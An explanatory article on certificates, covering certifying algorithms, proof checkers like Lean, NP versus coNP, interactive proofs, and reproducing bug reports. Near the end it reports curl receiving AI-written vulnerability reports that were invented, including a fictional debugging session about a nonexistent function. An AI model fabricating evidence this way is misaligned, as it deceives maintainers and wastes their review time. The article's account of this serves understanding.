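# Checkable Certificates: Why Flaws Are Easier to Confirm Than Their Absence

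## What is a certificate?

A certificate is data that accompanies a claim and lets someone else confirm the claim without trusting its source or repeating the work behind it. For example, someone who says that 1,000,036,000,099 is not a prime number can add that it equals 1,000,003 times 1,000,033, which anyone can confirm with one multiplication. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, trace the idea back to al-Khwarizmi, whose book on algebra gave a partial check for multiplication. Today certificates matter wherever people depend on a program too complicated to trust. This happens in algorithm libraries, software verification, cryptography and, lately, mathematics, where AI systems write proofs and a separate program checks them.

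Some claims are much easier to certify than others. A single file that crashes a program is enough to show that the program can crash, but no single file can show that it never will.

### Existential and universal claims

Suppose a function f takes a whole number and returns a whole number, and returning 0 counts as a flaw. "Some x makes f(x) equal 0" is an existential claim, a claim that at least one case of some kind exists, while "f(x) is never 0" is a universal claim, a claim about every case. Exactly one of the two is true, and a single x with f(x) = 0 proves the first and refutes the second. Such an x is a counterexample to the universal claim. It is also a witness, meaning a certificate that consists of an example, and anyone who doubts it can check it by running f once on x.

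Runs that return something other than 0 prove much less, unless there are few enough inputs to try them all. If f takes 16-bit inputs, a computer that does a billion runs a second can try all 65,536 in under a tenth of a millisecond, which settles whether f ever returns 0. With 64-bit inputs, the same computer would need about 585 years.

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) did this calculation for a real machine. His university had a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 such multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform a negligible share of them in its lifetime, but its users needed every one to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones they would ask for. Dijkstra's famous remark about this problem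 comes from *Structured programming*, an August 1969 working paper for a NATO conference in Rome, where he wrote that one can test a program "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". *Software Engineering Techniques* (Buxton and Randell, 1970) records his shorter version from the conference that October: "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs."

"Never" is too strong if taken literally. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that testing can show their absence when a function has finitely many inputs and the tester tries them all, as is possible with the 16-bit f. Dijkstra's own argument was also narrower than the slogan, since he held that a convincing demonstration of correctness is impossible only as long as one treats the mechanism as a black box. He concluded that one should look inside.

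Looking inside can change everything. Suppose that f(x) = x² + x + 1. The first two terms equal x(x + 1), a product of two neighbouring whole numbers. One of any two neighbours is even, so the product is even, so f(x) is odd, and 0 is not odd. That covers 64-bit inputs as easily as 16-bit ones, and it does in a few lines what would take 585 years of runs. The argument depends on the formula, though, and for most functions of practical interest nobody has anything so short. (Complexity theorists study the contrast under the names NP and coNP.)

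An audit of an AI model is a search for ways the model misbehaves, often done by people outside the company that built it. An interpretability claim is a statement about how the model's network computes its outputs, such as that a certain group of units detects false sentences. Both raise the same question as f. A negative audit, which looks for a flaw and finds none, invites a universal claim about the model, and an explanation of the network is usually a universal claim itself, but the evidence in either case comes from a tiny share of the possible inputs.

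### Programs that justify their answers

The greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21. It is easy to check that 21 divides both numbers. The claim that no larger number does is universal, and one could confirm it by trying every candidate, but the equation 21 = 7 × 462 − 3 × 1071 gives a shorter proof. Any number that divides both 462 and 1071 must also divide the right-hand side, so it divides 21 and cannot be larger. The multipliers 7 and −3 are therefore a certificate of absence, here the absence of a larger common divisor. A standard extension of Euclid's method produces them along with the answer. McConnell and colleagues call an algorithm that returns a certificate with every output a certifying algorithm. A separate program, the checker, takes the original input, the output and the certificate, and accepts only if the certificate supports the output.

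Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher came to the idea through an embarrassing bug in their software library, LEDA. In 1991 the library gained a program that decided whether a graph is planar, meaning that its points and connecting lines can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. The program followed a published algorithm with a correctness proof. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the program had declared non-planar, together with a drawing of it that had no crossings. They needed some days to find the bug.

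The drawing was a witness. The program's verdict was a universal claim, that no such drawing exists, and the only evidence for it was the algorithm's reputation. Mehlhorn and Näher rewrote the test so that each "not planar" verdict came with a certificate, a part of the graph that has one of two shapes that can't be drawn without crossings (the simpler has five points, each connected to all the others). Kuratowski's theorem guarantees that every non-planar graph contains one of these shapes. Users don't need that theorem to check a certificate. They only need to understand why the two shapes are impossible to draw, which takes a paragraph to explain, and confirm that the shape they were given is part of their graph.

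When the checker accepts a certificate of this kind, the user knows only that the program was right about this graph. Software verification is concerned with whether a program is right on all its inputs. In that field, a "verifier" is a tool that searches for the verdict on a system, whereas cryptographers use the word for the party that does the checking. "Witness" in software verification also means the standard file that a tool supplies with its verdict, whether that verdict is "correct" or "faulty".

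### Finding, storing and checking

People who call a certificate "cheap" or "expensive" may be referring to the work needed to find the evidence, the space needed to store it, or the work needed to check it. These three quantities differ greatly for the function f with 64-bit inputs and outputs, on the same computer as before.

| Evidence | Finding it | Storing it | Checking it |
|---|---|---|---|
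| An x with f(x) = 0 | up to 585 years | 8 bytes | one run |
| A log of every output, none of them 0 | 585 years | about 148 exabytes | another 585 years |
| The odd-number argument for x² + x + 1 | some insight into the formula | a few lines | a minute's reading |

The log is not a certificate, because a reader who distrusts its author has to run f again on every entry, which repeats the search. McConnell and colleagues exclude records of a program's run in general, arguing that showing why such a record proves the program's answer amounts to proving the program correct.

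Certificates for ordinary algorithms take less work, and checking them is usually the smallest part of it. All the checkers that McConnell and colleagues discuss run in time proportional to the size of what they read. Finding a certificate may add no running time or a lot. For some problems, the best known algorithm already produces one. For planarity testing, certification multiplies the running time by between 2 and 10. To test whether a graph stays connected after the removal of any two points, the best certifying method in 2010 took time proportional to the square of the number of points, whereas methods that gave only the answer took time proportional to the size of the graph.

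McConnell and colleagues proved that any deterministic program with a formal correctness proof can return certificates with only a constant factor of extra time. The certificate consists of the program text, the correctness proof and a record of the run. They concede that this isn't a practical method, since people turn to certificates precisely when a correctness proof is out of reach. But the result shows that certifying an answer is never harder than proving the whole program correct.

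### Why the searcher needs no trust

LEDA's planarity program had 900 lines of code, and its checkers had 130. For another problem, finding the largest set of connections in a graph with no two sharing a point, the program had 280 lines and the checker had 26. Someone who reads the checker and understands why its test suffices can ignore the main program. Even if the main program has bugs, uses a mistaken algorithm, or runs on a stranger's server, the worst it can do is produce an answer that the checker rejects.

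*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) applied this idea to programs from untrusted sources. A computer's owner publishes a safety policy, a formal statement of what outside code may do. Anyone who wants to run code there must attach a proof that the code obeys the policy, and the computer checks the proof before first running the code. The code's producer does the difficult work of constructing the proof only once, however often the code runs. A digital signature would show only who wrote the code, which could still be unsafe because trustworthy people make mistakes. If someone alters the code or the proof, the check normally fails, and in the few cases where it succeeds, the altered code still obeys the policy.

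Mathematicians now use the same arrangement with AI. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which a small program called the kernel checks every proof. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) describe the design as a small trusted checker paired with a search that may be untrustworthy, whether it is done by a person, a conventional program or an AI system. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that OpenAI put its September results on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow entirely into Lean. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had a parallel project, published three results with Lean proofs and held back another because its check had not finished.

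### What a checked certificate still rests on

A checker, or verifier, is sound if it never accepts a false claim. It may still reject true ones, and even a checker that rejected everything would be sound. A rejection therefore doesn't show that the answer is wrong, because the certificate alone may be defective. An acceptance by a sound checker shows that the answer meets the specification, which is the precise statement of what counts as a flaw or as correct behaviour. McConnell and colleagues give the example of a checker for sorting that tests only whether the output list is in order. It would accept a program that ignored its input and returned some other sorted list, so it must also test that the input and output contain the same elements.

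The trusted base is everything that must be right for a checked certificate to establish its claim. It includes the checker, the specification and the model of the system. For example, the model might use ordinary arithmetic, in which x + 1 is never 0 when x is 0 or more. On a computer with 64-bit unsigned numbers, however, adding 1 to the largest number wraps round to 0. The program can therefore have a flaw even though the proof about the model is correct.

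Something very similar happened in April 2026. Ten AI agents had written a version of the compression library zlib in Lean and proved, among other things, that decompressing compressed data returns the original for any input under a gigabyte. That theorem alone would also hold for a pair of functions that left the data unchanged. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, an AI agent ran more than 105 million tests on the program. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but found two bugs elsewhere. The part that reads archive files had no theorems about it, and it ran out of memory and crashed when given a 156-byte file with a declared content size of several exabytes. The other bug was in Lean's own runtime, the C++ code beneath every compiled Lean program. Adding 24 to an enormous size wrapped round to a tiny one, so the program reserved about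 23 bytes and then tried to read far more into them.

The usual defence is to keep the trusted base small. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2002) describes a trusted base for proof-carrying code in which the logic, the safety policy and the checker together take fewer than 2,700 lines. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) gives a method for proving that a checker accepts the valid witnesses and no others. That proof also needs a checker, so at some point people have to rely on a program because they have read it and others have tried to break it.

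Such reliance can fail. On 28 July, Lean's maintainers repaired a kernel fault that had let a malicious program get any statement approved, including false ones (Lean, 2026). An honest mistake was unlikely to trigger the fault, but a searcher bent on acceptance might, and checkers exist to withstand that kind of searcher. Partly for this reason, Lean's developers encourage outsiders to write independent kernels, since a disagreement between two kernels exposes a bug that neither would reveal alone (Lean, 2026). One of these kernels, nanoda, did not share the July fault. But Ramana Kumar, who discovered the fault, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and a separate bug in nanoda.

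## Why is it harder to show that no flaw exists?

Complexity theorists compare existential and universal claims by asking how long their certificates have to be. Their standard example is satisfiability. A formula is a list of clauses, each made of alternatives such as "x or y", where every letter stands for true or false. The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of truth values to the letters makes every clause true. For example, the clauses "x or y", "not x or y" and "not y or z" are all true when all three letters are true. If a fourth clause, "not y or not z", is added, no assignment works, because the first two clauses force y to be true whatever x is, and the last two then require z to be both true and false.

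Many questions about flaws translate into this form. For the 64-bit function f of the previous section, an engineer can write a formula whose satisfying assignments correspond exactly to the inputs on which f returns 0. The formula has one letter for each input bit and one for each intermediate result, and it is satisfiable exactly when f has the flaw.

A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every yes has a short certificate that a sound checker can verify quickly. The certificate's length and the checker's running time must both be at most polynomial in the length of the input, that is, bounded by a fixed power of it. Satisfiability is in NP because a satisfying assignment is such a certificate. A problem is in coNP if every no has a certificate of this kind. Unsatisfiability is in coNP because a satisfying assignment shows that the answer to "is this formula unsatisfiable?" is no. It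 is an open question whether unsatisfiability is also in NP, which would mean that every unsatisfiable formula has a certificate of this kind.

### Does every unsatisfiable formula have a short proof?

In 1979 Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow defined a proof system for unsatisfiability as any polynomial-time checker that takes a formula and a proposed proof, never accepts a proof for a satisfiable formula, and accepts at least one proof for each unsatisfiable one. A truth table can serve as such a proof, but it has 2^n rows for a formula with n variables. Cook and Reckhow showed that some proof system has a polynomial-length proof for every unsatisfiable formula if and only if NP = coNP.

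If such a system exists, its proofs are short certificates, so unsatisfiability is in NP. Every problem in coNP translates efficiently into unsatisfiability, so all of coNP is in NP. Swapping yes and no answers then shows that all of NP is in coNP, so the two classes are equal. Conversely, if NP = coNP, then unsatisfiability is in NP, and the checker for its certificates is the proof system.

Most complexity theorists expect NP and coNP to differ, but as of early December 2026 nobody has proved it. A proof would also show that P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, differs from NP. If P = NP, a fast algorithm could decide satisfiability, and reversing its answers would decide unsatisfiability, so NP and coNP would be equal. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute still lists P versus NP as unsolved. On 23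 November, OpenAI and Anthropic published independent proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* explains that this result doesn't automatically imply P ≠ NP.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT, which is satisfiability with at most three alternatives per clause, takes time exponential in n, the number of letters. This autumn OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it with algorithms that count the satisfying assignments in time 2^O(n log log n / √log n), according to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. When the count is zero, a record of the run qualifies as a proof in Cook and Reckhow's sense, because a checker can retrace each step. Unsatisfiable 3-SAT formulas therefore have proofs slightly shorter than exponential,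 though still far from polynomial. Brunner and colleagues propose replacing the hypothesis with a weaker one from 1990, which allows this much improvement and little more. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type gain nothing on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 letters, far more than anyone could write down.

We would also learn little about any particular formula from settling whether NP equals coNP. If the two classes are equal, the polynomial that bounds proof length might be n^1000, and the proofs would be useless in practice. If they differ, every proof system has infinitely many unsatisfiable formulas whose shortest proofs exceed any given polynomial, but the formula someone cares about may not be one of them. No single formula is hard for every proof system, because a checker can include the unsatisfiability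 of any given unsatisfiable formula as an axiom. The formula then has a one-line proof in that system, although somebody must first find out that the axiom is true.

A famous case is the problem of finding the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. The general problem is NP-complete, meaning that an efficient algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. On 18 March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a trip of 855,597 units, which anyone with the map data could check. By June, as Eurasia Review recounts, researchers had shown that no trip could be shorter than 855,528 units. This bound was already useful, because it showed that Helsgaun's trip was at most 69 units too long. The lower bound reached 855,597 on 20 May 2004, after computation equivalent to about 85 years on one of the machines, which proved that no shorter trip existed. Proving this took far more work than finding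 the trip.

### The same claim in different proof languages

For some proof systems, mathematicians have shown without any assumption about NP and coNP that certain proofs must be long. The best-known is resolution, whose only rule combines a clause containing x with one containing "not x" to give a clause with all their remaining alternatives. In the four-clause example, "x or y" and "not x or y" give "y", while "not y or z" and "not y or not z" give "not y". Combining these two results gives the empty clause, which can't be true because it has no alternatives. This proof takes three steps and avoids a search through eight assignments.

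It is impossible to put n + 1 pigeons in n holes with at most one pigeon in each, but we can write the claim that this happens as a formula. The formula has one letter for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, meaning "this pigeon is in this hole". One clause for each pigeon requires it to be in some hole, and one clause for each hole and each pair of pigeons forbids the pair to share that hole. With 10 holes, there are 110 letters and 561 clauses. In 1985, Armin Haken proved that the shortest resolution proof that the formula is contradictory grows exponentially with n, although the formula grows only roughly as n³.

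The cutting planes proof system gives a much shorter proof because it can add inequalities, divide them and round. True and false become 1 and 0, and the clauses become inequalities. Each pigeon's letters add up to at least 1, so all the letters together add up to at least n + 1. If each hole's letters add up to at most 1, the same total is at most n, a contradiction. The formula only forbids pairs of pigeons from sharing a hole, so the bound for a whole hole has to be derived. For three pigeons with letters a, b and c for the same hole, the pairs give a + b ≤ 1, a + c ≤ 1 and b + c ≤ 1. Adding these gives 2a + 2b + 2c ≤ 3, and dividing by 2 gives a + b + c ≤ 1.5. Since the left side is a whole number, it is at most 1. Repeating this for larger groups takes only polynomially many steps.

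Resolution itself becomes strong enough if a proof may introduce new letters as abbreviations. Cook showed in 1976 how to use them to remove one pigeon and one hole at a time. Each round moves any pigeon in the last hole to the last pigeon's hole, then deletes the last pigeon and the last hole. New letters describe each new arrangement, and after n − 1 rounds two pigeons remain for one hole. The proof has polynomial length. DRAT, the proof format that most SAT solvers use, also allows new letters.

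Haken's theorem therefore applies only to resolution, and a certificate may be long because its author chose the wrong language. Proving NP ≠ coNP would mean showing that, in every possible language, some family of formulas needs proofs longer than polynomial. Researchers have been showing this for stronger and stronger systems. Nobody has shown it for Frege systems, which are ordinary textbook logic, where each line of a proof can be any formula. Researchers have shown it for versions in which the lines may nest "and" and "or" only to a fixed depth. The problem for versions whose lines can also count remainders modulo a prime had been open since the late 1980s, when Razborov and Smolensky proved the corresponding theorems for circuits.

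That began to change this year. A proof by Braun, produced with AI assistance, gave an exponential lower bound for a version of resolution that can reason about odd and even sums, as Conneryd (2026) describes in *Random (log n)-CNF Formulas Are Hard for Depth-2 Frege with Modular Gates*. Conneryd's paper, dated 30 October, shows that, with high probability, certain randomly chosen formulas are unsatisfiable but have no polynomial-length proof of this in depth-2 Frege systems that can count remainders. Two OpenAI models mainly conceived the paper's proofs. Depth 3 remains open, so the known bounds are still far from covering every proof system.

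### Universal claims with short certificates

A claim about all possible cases can still have a short certificate. Suppose that someone wants to colour the points of a graph red or blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour. A valid colouring certifies that this is possible, and anyone can check it by looking at each line once. "No colouring works" is a claim about all 2^n colourings of n points, which is more than 10^30 colourings for 100 points. An odd cycle, a closed path with an odd number of lines, is a short certificate for this claim. The colours must alternate along any path, so after an odd number of lines the path would return to its starting point with the wrong colour.

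An algorithm can always produce one certificate or the other. Suppose five points A, B, C, D and E are joined in a ring, and the search starts by colouring A red. Its neighbours B and E must be blue, so C, next to B, and D, next to E, must both be red, but a line joins C and D. That line and the paths back to A, C–B–A and D–E–A, form an odd cycle of five lines. In general, the search spreads outwards from a starting point and colours each new point by its distance, red for even and blue for odd. If a line joins two points of the same colour, their distances are both even or both odd, so that line and the paths back to where they meet form a cycle with an odd number of lines. If no line joins two points of the same colour, the colouring is valid. A graph in several pieces needs one search per piece.

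A graph has no valid two-colouring exactly when it contains an odd cycle, so finding one odd cycle proves that every two-colouring fails. With three colours, a valid colouring still proves that the graph can be coloured, but the problem becomes NP-complete. If every graph that can't be three-coloured had a short, easily checked proof of this, NP would equal coNP.

Systems of linear inequalities have a theorem of the same kind. Suppose that x + 2y ≤ 4 and 3x + y ≤ 7, and someone claims that no x and y satisfying both can also satisfy x + y ≥ 4. There are infinitely many pairs to consider, but adding twice the first inequality to the second gives 5x + 5y ≤ 15, so x + y is at most 3. The multipliers 2 and 1 are the main part of the certificate. In standard form, the last condition becomes −x − y ≤ −4 and has the multiplier 5. Adding the three multiplied inequalities gives 0 ≤ −5, which is a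 contradiction.

Farkas' lemma, from the beginning of the twentieth century, states that this always works. For a matrix A and a vector b, exactly one of the following is true:

- some vector x satisfies Ax ≤ b;
- some vector y with no negative entries satisfies yᵀA = 0 and yᵀb < 0.

The vector y lists the multipliers. As with Kuratowski's theorem, a checker needs only the easy half of the lemma, which says that adding inequalities with non-negative multipliers gives another valid inequality. When the numbers in A and b are fractions, the multipliers can also be fractions of polynomial length. The same idea, called duality, certifies the best answer in linear programming, which maximises or minimises a linear expression under linear constraints. In the example, the largest possible x + y is 3, because x = 2 and y = 1 reach it and the multipliers rule out anything larger. The lower bounds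 on the Swedish tour also came from linear programs.

The lemma no longer applies when the unknowns must be whole numbers. The equation 2x = 1 has a solution, x = ½, so no multipliers can refute it, but it has no whole-number solution. The pigeonhole inequalities also have a fractional solution but no whole-number one. When n is at least 2, putting 1/n of each pigeon in each of the n holes satisfies them all, which is why the proof above had to round. Solving linear inequalities in whole numbers is NP-complete.

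Prime numbers are a more surprising case, because "n is prime" means that no number from 2 to n − 1 divides n. In 1975 Vaughan Pratt showed that every prime has a short certificate. It consists of a number a and the prime factors of n − 1. The checker confirms that a^(n−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by n, and that a^((n−1)/q) does not for any of the prime factors q. For n = 101, a = 2 works. The prime factors of 100 are 2 and 5. When divided by 101, 2^100 leaves 1, but 2^50 leaves 100 and 2^20 leaves 95, so 101 is prime. These tests show that the powers of a leave n − 1 different remainders, none of which shares a factor greater than 1 with n. The remainders must therefore be all the numbers from 1 to n − 1, so no number from 2 to n − 1 divides n.

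Each q needs its own certificate, but the numbers shrink so quickly that the total length stays polynomial in the number of digits. Finding the certificate is harder because it requires factoring n − 1. According to MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021), mathematicians have known since the mid-1970s that primality is in NP, but first proved that it is in P in 2002. For more than 25 years, they knew that every prime had a short certificate but had no guaranteed fast way to decide whether a number was prime.

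McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues turned such theorems into a principle of program design, and two-colouring is the first tutorial example in their survey. The programmer first decides what evidence would convince a user of each possible answer, then designs an algorithm that collects it. They argue that only such certifying algorithms are satisfactory for complex tasks. Their 26-line checker for matchings, which are sets of lines with no two sharing a point, relies on a theorem of Jack Edmonds. The universal claim to be checked is that no matching is larger than the one the program found. The certificate labels each point with a whole number so that every line either has an end labelled 1 or has two ends with the same label, 2 or more. A matching can contain at most one line for each point labelled 1, and at most k/2 lines, rounded down, among k points that share a higher label. No matching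 can have more lines than the sum of these limits, so if the program's matching has that many, no larger one exists. In a triangle, labelling all three points 2 allows at most 3/2 lines, rounded down to 1, so a matching of one line is the largest possible.

### Flaws that have no witness

The absence of a flaw can also be easier to confirm than its presence. Suppose the flaw is that a program runs forever on a particular input. If the program eventually stops, the number of steps it takes is a certificate that the flaw is absent, because a checker can run the program for that many steps and confirm that it stops. If the program never stops, watching it can't confirm the flaw, because a program that has run for a year may still stop later.

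Some endless runs do have finite witnesses. If a program returns to exactly the same state, including its memory, and reads no new input, it will repeat the same loop forever. Another program might start with x = 1 and keep adding 1 until x is negative. In ordinary arithmetic, this program never repeats a state, but we can still prove that it never stops, because x is always positive.

However, no system of certificates can cover every case. Suppose a sound checker accepted some finite certificate for every program that runs forever. Then one could decide whether any program stops by running it one step at a time and, between steps, giving the checker the next text from a list of all finite texts. Either the program would stop or the checker would accept, so the procedure would always finish with the right answer. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists. NP and coNP concern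 the length of certificates, but some programs that have the flaw of running forever have no certificate of any length that the checker accepts. The claim that a program stops on every input is even harder to certify, because in general neither the claim nor its denial has a finite certificate.

Such cases arise in practice whenever a requirement says that something must eventually happen, for example that a server must answer every request. If the server hasn't answered after ten seconds, it has broken a requirement to answer within ten seconds, but it may still meet a requirement to answer eventually. Real computers have finite memory, so one that runs forever without outside input must eventually repeat a state. But a machine with m bits of memory has 2^m states, so the first repeat may take as many as 2^m steps.

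### Asking questions instead of reading a proof

A client may be able to test a proof that is too long to read by questioning whoever claims to have it. In an interactive proof, a client with limited computing power exchanges messages with a prover whose power is unlimited, and chooses some of its questions at random. An honest prover can always convince the client of a true claim, but any prover has at most a tiny chance of convincing it of a false one. An ordinary certificate is a special case where the prover sends a single message and the client is never wrong. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs exist for every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Unsatisfiability is one of these problems, so a client can confirm it in polynomial time even if the formula has no short proof.

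The method relies on the fact that two different polynomials in one variable, of degree at most d, agree at no more than d points. If a prover sends a wrong polynomial of degree 6 and the client evaluates it at a point chosen at random from a billion, the chance that it gives the correct value is at most six in a billion.

Early protocols made the prover go through all the assignments, which is far slower than running a SAT solver. In *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT*, Czerner, Esparza and colleagues (2026) built a protocol around the Davis–Putnam procedure of 1960, which eliminates variables one at a time. To eliminate x, the procedure uses the resolution rule to combine every clause that contains x with every clause that contains "not x", then deletes the clauses it started from. When no variables remain, the original formula is unsatisfiable exactly if the empty clause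 has appeared. The intermediate formulas can grow exponentially long, so a weak client can't read them.

The protocol replaces each of these formulas with a polynomial. It turns x into 1 − x, "not x" into x³, "or" into multiplication and "and" into addition. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the polynomial is 0 exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula. The cube keeps the clauses with x separate from those with "not x", so the protocol can eliminate x by simple arithmetic that turns a₃x³ + a₁x + a₀ into −a₃a₁ + a₁ + a₀. A similar rule simplifies repeated variables. All calculations are modulo a large prime, which keeps the numbers short.

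Czerner and colleagues work through a formula with three letters and six clauses. Eliminating the letters leaves two copies of the empty clause, whose polynomial is the constant 2. The prover first claims this value, then sends the polynomial of the formula one step earlier, 2z³ − z + 1. The client applies the elimination rule and gets −2·(−1) + (−1) + 1 = 2, which matches the claim. It then chooses z = 4, where the polynomial equals 125, and the prover has to support that value using the formula before that one. They continue back to the original formula in the same way. When a polynomial has several letters, the client has already fixed random values for all but one, so the prover sends only a short polynomial in the remaining letter. At the end, the client itself evaluates the original formula's polynomial.

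A prover who wants to pass off a satisfiable formula as unsatisfiable has to start with a false number, because the true one is 0. In each round, sending the correct polynomial would expose the false number, so the prover must send a wrong one. The next number is then also false, unless the client happens to choose one of the few points where the two polynomials agree. If this never happens, the client's final calculation exposes the lie. The polynomials have degree at most 6, and n letters take n(n + 1)/2 rounds. With 50 letters and a prime near 2^61, the chance of fooling the client is below one in a hundred trillion.

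Czerner and colleagues wrote a program called icdp to measure how much work this takes. Its prover is about 1,000 lines of code and its client 100. They generated 108 unsatisfiable formulas from families known to be difficult, including several versions of the pigeonhole principle, and icdp solved 79 of them within 20 minutes each. For these 79, they compared icdp with ordinary written proofs from the same Davis–Putnam procedure and with proofs from kissat, a modern SAT solver.

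| Cost of the interactive proof | Compared with a written Davis–Putnam proof | Compared with a proof from kissat |
|---|---|---|
| Prover's time | longer by a nearly constant factor | about 100,000 times longer |
| Prover's memory | grows with the square of the original | much larger |
| Client's time | about 10,000 times shorter in total | roughly 10 times shorter |
| Data sent to the client | grows roughly as the fifth root of the proof's size | more for many formulas, less for the larger ones |

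The client took at most 0.2 milliseconds on any formula, while the slowest check of a kissat proof took 347 milliseconds. If the fifth-root pattern continued, a petabyte proof would shrink to a few kilobytes of messages, but the experiments covered only far smaller proofs. A newer proof format that is faster to check might also remove the client's speed advantage. The main obstacle is the prover, because Davis–Putnam is so much slower than current methods that Czerner and colleagues see no practical use for their protocol yet. Whether something similar can work for modern solvers is still an open question.

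An interactive proof also can't be passed on to others the way a written certificate can. The client is convinced because it knows that it chose its questions at random, after the prover had committed to each answer. Someone who reads the messages later can't tell whether that is true or whether the two parties arranged the questions beforehand, so a second client who doesn't trust the first has to question the prover again.

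## When is a report of a flaw cheap to check?

Unlike an interactive proof, a written report of a flaw can be passed on. A file that crashes a program should convince later readers as easily as the first, provided that three conditions hold. The report must contain the complete input, meaning everything from outside that affects what the program does. The reader must be able to rebuild the environment in which the program failed, including its version, settings and operating system. And the specification must define failure precisely enough to be checked mechanically, without anyone's judgement. Reports about real software often fail to meet at least one of these conditions, but all three hold for the function f from the first section, because x is its only input, it returns the same value on any computer, and a 0 is a flaw by definition.

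### One file and a sanitizer

Suppose a C program prints name tags from a file. Each entry starts with the length of the name, and the program copies that many letters into a block of memory with room for 16. Someone reports that a file with a 20-letter name makes the program write past the end of the block. C doesn't check for this. The four extra letters may overwrite something important and crash the program, or land in unused memory and do no visible harm, so opening the file and waiting for a crash is a poor test of the report.

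A sanitizer makes the test reliable. It extends the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code, to insert a check before each use of memory. AddressSanitizer, which Google researchers published in 2012, keeps a table of the bytes that the program may use and puts a forbidden zone around every block. The maintainer builds the reported version with the sanitizer on and opens the file. The 17th letter falls into a forbidden zone, so the program stops and prints the kind of error, the line of code that attempted the write and the line that reserved the block. The maintainer can do this in a few minutes without having to trust the reporter.

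An alarm almost always indicates a real violation of C's memory rules. The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence that there is no violation, because a write that jumps over the forbidden zone into another block doesn't trigger an alarm. Even if a repair stops the alarm, a slightly different file may still cause a violation.

### Failures that depend on timing

Sometimes the file is only part of the input. Many programs run several threads, which are sequences of instructions that take turns on a processor or run at the same time. Suppose a counter stands at 5, and two threads each read it, add 1 and write the result back. If one thread finishes before the other starts, the counter ends at 7, but if both read it before either writes, it ends at 6. Programmers call this a race. The operating system may choose a different order in every run, and the reporter's file doesn't affect that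 order.

If the order of events that triggers a bug comes up once in a thousand runs, a maintainer who tries 100 times has about a 10% chance of seeing the failure. A 95% chance requires about 3,000 runs. A hundred clean runs therefore don't refute the report. Bugs that depend on clocks, random numbers or replies from other computers are hard to reproduce for the same reason.

A recording can make the input complete again. The tool rr records the order in which the threads ran and everything the program received from outside, so that a maintainer can replay the failing run. (A later section covers the standard file that verification tools use to describe such a run.) One can also change the specification to forbid data races. ThreadSanitizer reports a race when two threads use the same memory, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing in the program fixes their order. It can often detect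 the race even in a run where the counter happens to end at 7.

### Reports without a working example

Now suppose the report on the name-tag program contains no file, only the statement that the copying line can write past the end of its block. This is an existential claim without a witness. The maintainer has to find a suitable file to confirm it, or show that no file can bring an overlong name to that line to reject it, perhaps because an earlier part of the program blocks long names. Rejecting the report therefore requires proving a universal claim, so a reporter who leaves out the example leaves the reader with the harder job.

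The maintainers of curl, a program and library for transferring data with billions of installations, have had to do a lot of this work. The project used to pay for reports of vulnerabilities, which are bugs that an attacker could use to do harm. During 2025 it received more and more reports written with AI, and many were entirely made up. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes one that attributed a crash that doesn't happen to a nonexistent function. The evidence in the report was a fictional debugging session that included the contents of the processor's registers.

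Stenberg first tried to filter reports by their origin, according to LWN. He added a question about AI use to the submission form, but after three or four honest answers people stopped admitting to it. He banned reporters, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. All these measures rely on knowing something about the source, which a certificate should make unnecessary. According to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*, seven reports arrived within sixteen hours in January 2026. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability. The project stopped paying rewards and on 1 February left HackerOne, the platform where it had received the reports.

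### When everyone agrees on what happened

The invented reports then stopped, but the project still had reports to handle. It returned to HackerOne in March, without rewards. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports were arriving in April at about twice the 2025 rate, and that about 15 or 16% of them turned out to be vulnerabilities, slightly more than before the flood. By October the project had received hundreds of reports within a few months, all written with some help from AI. According to Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026), they are mostly accurate but far too long, and they often include a good reproducer, which is a set of steps or a small program that triggers the problem. Building one used to be a difficult part of the reporter's work and now takes "a prompt or two".

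A reproducer lets the maintainers see the behaviour for themselves, but they still need hours or days per report to decide whether it is a vulnerability, an ordinary bug or no bug at all. AI models and human reporters often get this wrong. Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that many recent reports concern strange combinations of options that do something unexpected but that hardly anyone would use. In others the problem occurs every time, so a developer who used curl in that way would notice it at once. In these cases everyone agrees on what the program did, and the dispute is over the specification.

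curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* lists what the security team considers when it rates a problem as Low, Medium, High or Critical. The list includes how hard an attack is, what access the attacker needs, how common the affected options and platforms are, and what damage could follow. A problem that is hard to trigger because of its timing may be rated Low, and so may one that basic testing would reveal. These are sensible considerations, but no checker could apply them. The maintainers can't simply ignore minor cases either. If they refuse a real vulnerability an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, the reporter can appeal and someone else will add it.

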